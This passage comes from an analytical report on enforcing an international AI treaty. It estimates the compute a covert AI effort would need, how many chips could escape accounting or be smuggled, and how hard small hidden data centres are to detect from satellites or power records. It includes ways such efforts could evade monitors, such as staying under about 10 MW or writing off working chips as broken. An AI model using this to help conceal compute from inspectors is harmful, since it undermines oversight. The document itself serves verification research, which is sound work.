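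A few 2026 papers disclose enough to estimate how much compute the reported experiments leave out. *LinMix*, on choosing the mixture of text for training, reports experiments that took about 34,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), out of about 51,000 for the whole project. *DeepLoop*, on models that pass data through the same layers repeatedly, reports experiments that took 3,700 GPU-hours and mentions about 7,000 more for variants and tests left out of the paper. Total compute was therefore 1.5 times the reported amount for *LinMix* and 2.9 times for *DeepLoop*. For *Who Needs Labels?*, a project on image models, the final runs took 4,947 of 34,673 GPU-hours, or about a seventh.

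All three projects are small, even after correcting for unreported work. They used chips about as fast as an H100. On 16 such chips, the number at which the draft agreement requires monitoring, they would have taken between four weeks and four and a half months. Failed experiments can run one after another on the same hardware, so they add more to the time a covert group needs than to the number of chips it has to hide.

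Proving that an idea works at scale is harder to do on a few chips. Barnett notes that this can take far more compute than the original experiments and that only some of the papers include it. Small tests can also mislead. Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. The draft agreement is meant to exploit this difficulty by requiring anyone training above 10²² FLOP on monitored chips to show the code to inspectors, who would check it against a list of approved techniques. A covert team could then test a new idea at scale only on hidden chips. MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring, so this obstacle could be serious or hardly matter.

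### DeepSeek's run and DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek-V3 shows how far a training run can differ from the research programme behind it. DeepSeek reported that the run used 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. The H800 is a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with the same computing speed but slower connections between chips, so the run needed about 2,000 H100e, or 2.7 MW at the working figure of 1.3 kW per chip. At $2 per GPU-hour, it cost $5.6 million, which drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

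DeepSeek warned that this excluded earlier research and ablation experiments. SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. According to heise online's *DeepSeek*, a German news report on the estimate, these were 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, and the company also had 10,000 older A100s. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's speed and an A100 about 31%, so the total is roughly 28,000 H100e, more than 13 times the cluster that trained V3.

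The estimate of 28,000 H100e comes from outside analysts and is best read as a ceiling on what DeepSeek's research could have used. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, and the two used them for trading and running finished models as well as for research and training. The chips were also spread over several locations.

DeepSeek's work on multi-head latent attention, a technique that reduces the memory a running model needs, suggests that published experiments can account for only a small part of the compute used in research. Patel and colleagues write that the technique took a team several months and considerable GPU time to develop. Barnett estimates that the published experiments used 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP, which the V3 training cluster could have completed in less than a day.

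### How laboratories divide their compute

Epoch AI has estimated how much of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute went to final training runs. Press reports based on investor documents gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025. Together these runs cost an estimated $500 million, a tenth of the total. The largest was probably GPT-4.5's, which Epoch AI thinks used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. The totals are approximate because the documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter.

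Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared those disclosures with the estimated cost of the companies' released models. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model whose training cost is very uncertain.

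These are shares of spending. Final runs would have a larger share of FLOP, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. But spending is the more useful measure for concealment, because a covert group has to house and power idle chips too.

Two smaller laboratories have published records of their compute use. One is the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that develops the open Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training the main 32-billion-parameter model in 56 days on 1,024 H100s, at a cost of $2.75 million. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) put the compute used to develop the whole Olmo 3 family, including a smaller model, at 8.34 million GPU-hours, about six times as much as the main model's training run. Tuning, ablations and failed runs used 82% of those hours. Generating synthetic data took a further 4.9 million hours on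 slower AMD chips.

Development had taken only about half of the compute for the institute's earlier models. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of stages in modern training. A project that only pre-trains a model has one main cycle of trial and error, while Olmo 3 had at least six. Development used 68.5% of the compute in pre-training but more than 91% in every post-training stage. Barnett's survey covers only pre-training, so it misses the stages where development takes the largest share of compute.

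The French laboratory Kyutai shared the logs for Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, found that the project used about 3 million GPU-hours over nine months, an average of about 500 H100s. Final runs took less than 4% of that compute, while debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. The ratio of total to final compute was higher for newer kinds of work. It was about 6.5 for the fairly conventional language model inside Moshi and about 40 for the main speech model, which had few precedents. López-Rauhut and colleagues suspect that records from established laboratories miss some early exploration, because those laboratories build on previous projects. Kyutai was new and had no previous projects to build on, which might also be true of a covert team.

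| Programme | Share for final runs | Total compute | Equivalent in H100s running for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | $5 billion | 285,000 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% | $216 million | 12,000 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% | $141 million | 8,000 |
| Olmo 3 | 18% | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 950 |
| Moshi | under 4% | 3 million GPU-hours | 370 |

The last column converts spending to chips at $2 per H100-hour. Denain and Wu consider prices from $1.50 to $3 plausible, which would put MiniMax between 5,400 and 10,700 chips. The Olmo 3 row leaves out the AMD chips.

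A research programme is also easier to split up than a single large training run. In the Moshi logs, 13% of the runs used 89% of the compute, and 42% of the runs took less than a day on one GPU. Separate experiments don't need to exchange data while they run, so a covert group could place them at different sites without distributed training. Only a few of Moshi's runs exceeded five GPU-years, and a run of that size would take two weeks on 128 chips.

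### The starting requirement, and whether it is falling

How much compute a covert effort needs at first depends on how much it has to discover for itself. Improving a single method has often taken 16 chips or fewer. Repeating a published recipe at the level of Olmo 3 or DeepSeek-V3 takes 1,000 to 2,000 H100e for two months, well below the satellite detection floor. A programme like those of MiniMax or Z.ai, which develop their own models some way behind the leaders, takes around 10,000 H100e for a year, which is roughly at that floor if all the chips are in one place. Keeping level with OpenAI in 2024 would have taken hundreds of thousands of H100e.

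If followers need less exploration than leaders, final runs should take a larger share of their compute. Denain and Wu looked for this effect in the company accounts. MiniMax fits, with a relatively high share for final runs, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from the Claude models for distillation. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu regard the evidence as inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error margins are wide. The Moshi logs support the idea more directly, because they allow a comparison of conventional and novel work within one laboratory.

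There is good evidence that final training runs can come to need less compute. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B, with comparable or better results. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out at the time that Llama 3.1 405B had taken 30.8 million GPU-hours, about 11 times as many as V3. At the frontier, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

No comparable evidence exists for whole programmes, because nobody has published complete records of two projects that independently reached the same capability in different years. The records that do extend over time show growth. The innovations Barnett studied used more compute each year, and the carbon emissions from developing Olmo 3 were about eight times those from developing an earlier series at the same institute. But these researchers had growing budgets and were pursuing better models, so their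 records describe a relative target and do not show that a fixed target was getting harder to reach.

The distinction has a large effect on a forecast. Suppose a covert effort needs 100,000 H100e today, a tenth for the final run and the rest for experiments. If the compute for the final run falls 3× a year and the compute for experiments stays the same, the effort needs about 90,400 H100e after three years. If both fall 3× a year, it needs 3,700. If the group already knows the recipe and can skip the experiments, it needs 10,000 today and 370 after three years. A group with something left to discover probably falls between the first two cases, because experiments are also training runs and better methods reduce the compute many of them need. It is also uncertain how much AI researchers could achieve with few experiments.

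## Hardware records: power, price and chips that cannot be traced

A covert effort has to buy, power and house its chips, however many H100e it needs. Better hardware makes this easier, but only for a group that can get it. Whether a group can get it depends on how well monitors track the world's chips.

### What better chips do for a hidden site

Energy efficiency determines how much electricity a site draws and how much heat it gives off. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year. This figure may not reflect the newest chips, because Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) already gave the same one. The 2026 overview also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean only 29% a year.

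Other data support both numbers. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, an improvement of about 1.32× a year. Since 2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, and the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months, according to its *AI energy use*. Dividing the annual growth in computing capacity by the annual growth in power capacity gives an efficiency gain of about 1.4× a year, which supports the higher number. A range of 1.3× to 1.4× covers all of this evidence. The speed of a single chip has grown faster, by about 1.6× a year since 2015, but newer chips also draw more power, so that figure overstates the electricity a hidden site would save.

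Chips use only about half of a site's electricity. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts their share at less than half, with much of the rest going to cooling. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) uses 10,200 watts for a server with eight H100s and adds 10% for the building, or 1.4 kW per chip. This is close to the working figure of 1.3 kW.

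Performance per dollar has improved at a similar pace. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all AI chips sold in each quarter by inflation-adjusted spending on them. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 49% more performance each year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). It bought only 6% more a year until mid-2024, then roughly twice as much within a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200. Twelve quarters with one big change of generation are a weak basis for a forecast. Since the early 2010s, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, or 32% a year, close to the 30% that Berg and Ho assumed.

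The evidence on computing power per rack comes from a product, not a fitted trend. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* describes the NVL72, a system that joins 72 chips in one rack. A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. One rack therefore holds about 180 H100e, eleven times the size at which the draft agreement requires monitoring.

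| Trend | Yearly rate | Site of 10,000 H100e built from H100s | Same site after three years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency | 1.3× to 1.4× | 13 MW | 4.7 to 5.9 MW |
| Price-performance | 1.3× to 1.5× | $260 million for the chips | $77 to $118 million |
| Computing power per rack | No fitted trend | – | 56 racks with today's NVL72 |

Floor space is a weak constraint. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site of 10,000 H100e fits in about 2,000 square metres, and six modern racks hold 1,000 H100e. But dense racks don't reduce the total heat, which still has to leave the building.

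More efficient chips also raise the detection floor, measured in H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten derive the satellite floor of 10,000 H100e from a power limit of about 10 MW. If that limit stays the same while chip efficiency improves for three years, 22,000 to 27,000 H100e will fit under it. A forecast misses this effect if it keeps the floor fixed in H100e, and counts it twice if it adjusts for better chips by both raising the floor and lowering the requirement.

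### Frontier performance on consumer hardware

In 2025, Epoch AI found that frontier-level performance became available on a good gaming card within about a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, in October 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months in cyber security skills. Not all of these models can run on a home computer, because the largest need many chips.

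These lags apply to running a finished model, not training one, and a developer under a halt could not legally train a successor to that model. But consumer hardware is a gap in monitoring efforts that mainly need to run existing models, because Koopmanschap and Barten's chip count excludes gaming cards. Scher considers whether a violator might buy large numbers of gaming cards and modify them for AI, but thinks monitors would very likely notice.

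### Stuck with old chips

These hardware trends describe what a customer can buy. If monitors track every new chip, a covert group has only the chips hidden before monitoring began, and those chips don't become more efficient. Hardware progress then has little effect on the forecast.

How much this matters depends on the pace of algorithmic progress. Suppose an effort needs 100,000 H100e, or 130 MW, and must get below 10 MW. If methods improve 3× a year and chips 1.4×, its power needs fall 4.2× a year and drop below the limit after 1.8 years. If chips stop improving, it takes 2.3 years. If methods improve 10× a year, the difference is less than two months. Monitoring production therefore adds little delay by holding back chip efficiency. It helps more by stopping the untracked stock of chips from growing.

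The hidden chips could be fairly new. By the last quarter of 2025, Blackwell chips accounted for almost 80% of the spending in Epoch AI's price data, and H100s and H200s for about 1%. A government that planned to cheat would presumably hide recent chips shortly before it signed. A forecast should therefore apply the hardware trends up to the date when production monitoring starts and drop them afterwards.

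Old chips also remain usable after frontier developers replace them. Epoch AI measured how long leading chip designs stay in use for frontier training, from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Developers then move to newer chips because these do more per dollar and per watt, but a covert group that cannot get newer chips has no such reason to stop using its old ones.

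Prices may even rise for such a group. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That markup cancels one to two years of improvement at the recent rate, and a treaty that made such chips scarcer would probably raise it.

The main exception is a country that can make its own chips outside the monitored supply chain. Huawei's Ascend chips, about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025, come from a separate manufacturing chain that the company built up after American export controls cut it off from TSMC. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms had produced chips equivalent to about 904,000 Nvidia H100s in total, but doubts that the chips deliver their advertised performance. If inspectors could not enter the factories that make these chips, the forecast would again have to account for the pace of Chinese hardware progress.

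### How chip accounting works

Nobody outside government has yet done chip accounting with access to the manufacturers' books. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the best public figures, estimates production from company earnings, analysts' reports and news stories. Epoch AI then divides the chips among owners using similar evidence, according to its *FAQ* on chip ownership, and neither step involves counting chips in a building.

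| Status of the 20.2 million chips | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a named company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Linked only to China | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners | 3.36 million | 17% |
| In a data centre that Epoch AI has identified (overlaps with the rows above) | about 3 million | 15% |

The most important fact about these records is that analysts can identify the buyer for most of the chips (first row) but the building for only 15% (last row). Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a determined search would locate more of the chips.

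Buyers are easy to identify because a few companies buy so many of the chips. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the "other owners" category includes smaller owners, such as Tesla, for which it is confident in its estimates, so chips in that category are not necessarily missing. These findings are consistent with Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that only about a million chips will stay unaccounted for, though they give no calculation for it.

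The number of missing chips is the difference between two large totals, so a small error in either total changes it a lot. If the true number of chips sold were 5% higher than 20.2 million, about a million more would be missing. In most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for particular chips and quarters, the upper end is about twice the lower. Errors in separate estimates partly cancel in the total, but public data can't distinguish a million missing chips from none, or from two million. Under an agreement, inspectors could check factory and shipping records, which should reduce this error considerably.

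Delays between sale and first use also make hidden chips harder to identify, because a chip waiting in a warehouse looks the same in the records as one that someone is hiding. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 but were operating only about 16 million, assuming a three-month delay. The other four million were in transit, in storage or waiting for a building. That is several times the number of chips Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay missing.

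The number of chips is also a poor guide to what they can do. The world's chips average about one H100e each, but a million missing B200s would amount to 2.5 million H100e and a million missing H20s to only 150,000. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China within the export rules, has little arithmetic speed but a lot of memory bandwidth and, according to ChinaTalk, is arguably better than the H100 for running models. Chinese buyers legally acquired about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e. Measuring a stock of chips in H100e can therefore considerably understate its usefulness to a covert effort that mainly runs finished models.

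Ownership records also don't show who uses a chip. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could access about a million H100e (range 600,000 to 1.8 million) in foreign data centres over the internet. Inspectors could find those chips and still not know who was using them. But the chips themselves are not hidden, so this is a problem for the supervision of declared sites.

### What smuggling reveals

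The export controls on China provide a real-world test of chip accounting. The United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips out of China since October 2022, and buyers have had strong reasons to get around the rules. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

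Epoch AI made two separate estimates and combined them. One covers diversion, the point at which chips leave the legal supply chain. It begins with a list of cases from indictments and news investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. In outline, the calculation is:

chips smuggled = chips in known cases × share of the allegations that is accurate ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

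A median accuracy of 80% and a median detection rate of about 25% would give roughly 900,000 H100e. Epoch AI also discounts individual cases, for example by allowing for the possibility that only half of the chips in the largest case reached China. Its median estimate is therefore lower, at 530,000 H100e, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate affects the result most and has the least evidence behind it. The estimate draws on research into other offences, where authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI allowed a range of 10% to 80%, though a footnote gives 10% to 60%. Two of the listed cases also make up almost 90% of the total. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips.

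The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had recorded equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 chips come to about 111,000 H100e, enough for a covert effort at the top of the range considered here. Nobody has shown where they went, but the case shows that a company's name in an ownership database does not prove that the company still has the chips.

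The other estimate covers resale inside China, where selling the banned chips is legal and dealers advertise. The *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found a similar number. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers (20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each sold in a year (204 to 12,000, with a higher ceiling for the months when the United States also banned the H20). It then scaled up to include chips that never pass through a dealer, which it put at about 18% of the total. The median estimate was 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

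Epoch AI combined the two estimates by drawing random values from each and averaging them, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Averaging made the final range, 290,000 to 1.6 million, narrower than either of the original ranges. That would be justified if the errors in the two estimates were independent, but several cases appear in both, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

Other estimates are of similar size, though they share much of their evidence. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025 and got a total of 452,000 H100e, and Epoch AI based its resale model on the same study. The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's 2025 figure by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000.

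Customs records give a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the Supermicro case's price per unit of computing power, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of these chips may also be in the known cases. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined six months of government records and concluded that its count of diverted chips almost certainly understates the total.

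Smuggled chips are not necessarily untracked, because China's government may know where many of them are and could declare them if it joined an agreement. But if that government broke the agreement, its rivals would have no sales records with which to trace the chips. Epoch AI's ownership figures for China exclude smuggled chips, so the public accounts must count them under another owner.

Gathering smuggled chips would take effort, because many passed through small dealers. One vendor described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips. A private group would struggle to assemble 100,000 this way, but a state could requisition them. Nvidia also would not service clusters of smuggled chips, although ChinaTalk notes that other engineers might learn to repair them.

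### How many chips would escape a treaty

Scher's guess that 10,000 to 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring looks optimistic beside these figures. The top of the range is half of Koopmanschap and Barten's million and less than the median estimate for smuggling to China alone. Since 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, the guess implies that monitors would find between 97.5% and 99.95% of the world's AI computing power. Scher had in mind governments that fear AI enough to accept very intrusive inspections, and said that nobody knows the number. Monitors might find most smuggled chips with that much cooperation, but otherwise a figure around a million or more is easier to defend.

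All of these estimates also refer to a stock that has since grown. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is rising 2.5× a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). When sales grow at a steady rate, the total sold so far eventually grows at the same rate. If monitors miss the same percentage every year, the number of missing chips grows just as quickly:

| End of year | Total sold, in H100e | 1% missing | 5% missing | Share that 100,000 H100e represents |
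|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 200,000 | 1 million | 0.5% |
| 2026 | 50 million | 500,000 | 2.5 million | 0.2% |
| 2027 | 125 million | 1.25 million | 6.25 million | 0.08% |

The figures for 2026 and 2027 extrapolate the trend, and recent shipments suggest that growth has continued. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom alone shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, three times the median estimate for all the AI chips smuggled to China through 2025.

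If the target is fixed, this growth makes an agreement harder to enforce with each year of delay. At the end of 2025, an error of 0.5% could hide a covert effort that needs 100,000 H100e. Two years later, an error of just 0.08% could hide the same effort, even if methods did not improve. The growth matters less for a relative target, because the requirement rises with the leader's computing power. Once an agreement halts or monitors production, the untracked stock stops growing, and its size depends mostly on how many chips existed at that point.

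### How fast hidden chips wear out

A stock of chips that nobody can replenish shrinks as chips fail. Scher relies on this but knows of no good estimate of how long it takes. Epoch AI says the lifetime of AI hardware is disputed and assumes it is several years. Neither Epoch AI nor ChinaTalk subtracts retired chips from its totals, so some of the chips that are unaccounted for have probably been scrapped.

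Without a measured failure rate, the best approach is to ask how high the rate would have to be to matter. For a hidden stock of 500,000 H100e:

| Assumed failures per year | Left after five years | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 387,000 | 13.5 years |
| 10% | 295,000 | 6.6 years |
| 20% | 164,000 | 3.1 years |

Meanwhile, algorithmic progress cuts the compute requirement by a factor g each year. If a share f of the chips fails each year, the number of efforts that the stock could supply changes by a yearly factor of

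g × (1 − f)

Chip failures outpace algorithmic progress only if f, the share of chips that fail each year, is greater than 1 − 1/g, where g is the factor by which better methods cut the compute required each year. If g is 3, two-thirds of the chips would have to fail every year. Even if g is 1.57, the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress, the threshold is 36%, and at that rate only about a quarter of the chips would survive three years. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's view that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. So if better methods keep reducing the compute required, chip failure alone cannot offset the reduction. Failure matters more if the requirement barely falls, as it might for a group whose experiments still take as much compute as before. If 10% of its chips failed each year, such a group would lose half its capacity in under seven years.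 It could slow the loss by keeping some chips switched off as spares, to the extent that failures come from use.

Chip failures also give owners a way to hide working chips, by reporting them as broken. If owners wrote off 10% of a declared stock of 20 million chips each year, and one in twenty of those 2 million chips still worked, they would gain 100,000 untracked chips a year. Inspectors would have to see every chip reported as broken destroyed, or the untracked stock could grow again after production had stopped.

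## Detection tests and studies of what a facility gives away

Chip records can put an upper limit on how many chips are missing, but someone still has to find the building that holds them. The satellite floor used so far, 10 MW or about 10,000 H100e, comes from a single test of one image classifier. Studies of how data centres look from outside give a physical reason to expect detection to get harder near that size, but they don't establish the exact threshold.

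### The test behind the 10 MW figure

Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) is an openly published program that classifies satellite images by whether they show a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every data centre in its sample above 10 MW but missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four misses are too few to prove that small sites escape detection. A classifier that recognised half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also has no site between 3.2 and 10 MW (about 2,500 to 7,700 H100e at 1.3 kW per chip), so performance could start to fall anywhere in that range.

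The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret too, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites were that large. If a test misses none of n sites, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 10% for 30 sites and 3% for 100.

A bigger gap is that Koopmanschap and Barten don't report the false-positive rate, the share of other buildings that the classifier wrongly labels as data centres. A program that labelled every building a data centre would also find all the real ones. This classifier missed four, so it doesn't do that, but its false-positive rate could still be 0.1% or 10%. In a search of a whole country, the higher rate would wrongly flag 100 times as many buildings as the lower one.

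Converting megawatts to chips adds a smaller uncertainty. Koopmanschap and Barten allow 1 kW per H100, which turns 10 MW into 10,000 H100e, while the working figure of 1.3 kW gives 7,700. Epoch AI publishes both power and computing capacity for four of the largest operating sites, which hold between 7,900 and 12,400 H100e for every 10 MW that their computing equipment can draw. So 10,000 is a reasonable round number for current hardware.

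### What a site gives away at each size

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so every site needs both power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how unusual a site's power use and cooling look as the site gets smaller. They compare manufacturers' cooling designs with a US government survey of commercial buildings, and take the number of data centres from a 2023 industry study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim.

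| Site (H100e) | Power | Typical cooling | How common such cooling is in US commercial buildings | Data centres worldwide with at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 3% of all buildings have central chillers | Up to 30,000 |
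| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning | 43% of all buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A site with 100,000 H100e draws about 130 MW and is hard to mistake for anything else. Epoch AI recognises large AI data centres by the combination of cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A warehouse of the same size has loading bays and trucks instead.

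At 10,000 H100e, the most distinctive sign is cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. The chips fit in about 2,000 square metres, but removing 10 MW of heat usually takes tall cooling towers on the ground or a large chiller plant. Cooling towers are common only on much larger buildings, such as American commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres, 43% of which have one. A single tower still proves little, because 3% of the several million smaller buildings have one, which is more than 100,000 buildings, but an array of towers beside a small building stands out.

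Equipment of this type is economical only above 5 to 10 MW. This is the best independent support for Clymer's result, because it explains why recognition might fail just below that range. It also means the floor depends on ordinary engineering choices, which differ between companies and countries and can change.

At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment is a set of long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad, the same as at hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-sized offices. At 100 H100e, it looks like the air conditioning at almost any shop.

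In electricity records, a data centre differs from most commercial buildings because it draws nearly the same power day and night, while their demand rises and falls with working hours. A utility can easily notice a steady 10 MW load but not easily tell what it is for, because many kinds of site draw power steadily. The count of 335 to 1,325 data centres is a 70% confidence interval, and Pilz and Heim think it is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. So do cryptocurrency mines, and the American government has identified 137 of them in the United States, with an average capacity of 75 MW. A steady 100 kW load could come from any of millions of ordinary commercial customers with refrigeration or night-time operations.

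Detecting a facility depends as much on access to evidence as on the facility's size. Utility records help only if the utilities share them, and a government that is cheating is unlikely to order them to. Aircraft can photograph a building from the side and in finer detail than a satellite can, but a state can close its airspace. Satellites can photograph a site without the state's permission, so the limit of satellite detection has become the standard figure for the floor.

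A sharper picture of a small site helps only if it reveals a feature that the thousands of similar buildings lack.

### False leads

The number of similar buildings matters because even an accurate detector makes mistakes. Suppose monitors scan a million buildings with a program that wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. They get 10,000 false leads. If the country contains ten hidden sites and the program flags them all, only one lead in a thousand is real. In general:

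share of leads that are real = H × d ÷ (H × d + N × f)

H is the number of hidden sites, d is the share of them that the program flags, N is the number of innocent buildings, and f is the false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate is 0.1%, one lead in a hundred is real. Cutting the rate to 0.01%, or one mistake per 10,000 innocent buildings, raises that to about one in eleven.

A million image tiles is a small number for a national search. *Detecting Brick Kiln Infrastructure at Scale* (2026), which looked for brick kilns in satellite images of Asian cities, used 520,800 tiles, each about 38 metres across, to cover Delhi alone. A search for data centres over the same tiles, with a false-positive rate of 1% per tile, would produce more than 5,000 false alarms.

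Monitors can shorten the list by requiring a second sign. If a flagged building must also have an unusually steady power draw, and 1% of innocent buildings have one by chance, the 10,000 false leads shrink to 100. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend such combinations and describe the visual and electrical evidence as independent. That seems too optimistic, because a factory or cryptocurrency mine with a large, steady load also produces a lot of heat, so it is more likely than other buildings to show both signs. Each extra test also misses some real sites. Two tests that each detect 90% of real sites together detect only 81%, if their misses are independent.

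The detection floor therefore depends partly on how many leads monitors can follow up. A regime that can visit 10,000 buildings a year could use a detector that would be useless to a regime limited to ten visits. Published estimates of the floor don't account for this.

### What open-source mapping finds and misses

Epoch AI's map, the largest public search for AI data centres, covers 96 sites with 15.1 GW of power for computing equipment. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these sites held 46% of the AI computing capacity operating worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. In November 2025, the map covered 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered, or about 19% of the compute then in operation, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

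Epoch AI's researchers learn of most data centres from company announcements, news stories, social media or databases, and then look for them in satellite images. For example, after the *New York Times* reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned the county for freshly cleared land, found large buildings and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Images sometimes also reveal data centres the researchers weren't looking for. They found Amazon and Microsoft data centres in Ohio this way, while already searching the same business park for part of a Meta site.

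Coverage is therefore a poor measure of what satellites can detect. Epoch AI gives priority to big sites, mostly in the United States, that began operating in 2024 or later, so the unmapped half of the world's capacity isn't necessarily hard to find. The sites already mapped are unusually easy to find, because they average 157 MW and most of their owners publicise them. A covert site would produce no press release and no public application for an air-quality permit, two of the sources the map relies on.

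Epoch AI says that it misses obscure sites and that many data centres below 100 MW (ten times Clymer's limit) could together hold a significant amount of compute. It also reports that a standard Amazon building can house tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside, although it expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. A large facility can apparently lack a visible signature even when its owner is not trying to hide it.

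Once researchers have found a site, they can measure it fairly well. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and works back to the power of the computing equipment. It gives an 80% chance that an estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The main risk is misidentifying the cooling equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

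An imagery analyst who had worked on Epoch AI's map came to similar conclusions in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Satellite images were useful for checking claims about known sites. In April 2025, the developer of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. Images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had permits for only 15.

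The analyst doubts that images can reveal unknown sites. Even the largest data centres may look too generic to identify without a prior lead, and smaller ones can occupy ordinary commercial buildings. The analyst also describes automated detection as still "primarily conceptual". This can be reconciled with Clymer's classifier if the classifier can recognise a large data centre in a given image but nobody has shown that it can search a country. Until someone does, 10 MW is better described as the threshold for a program to recognise known data centres than for monitors to find unknown ones.

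### What human sources add

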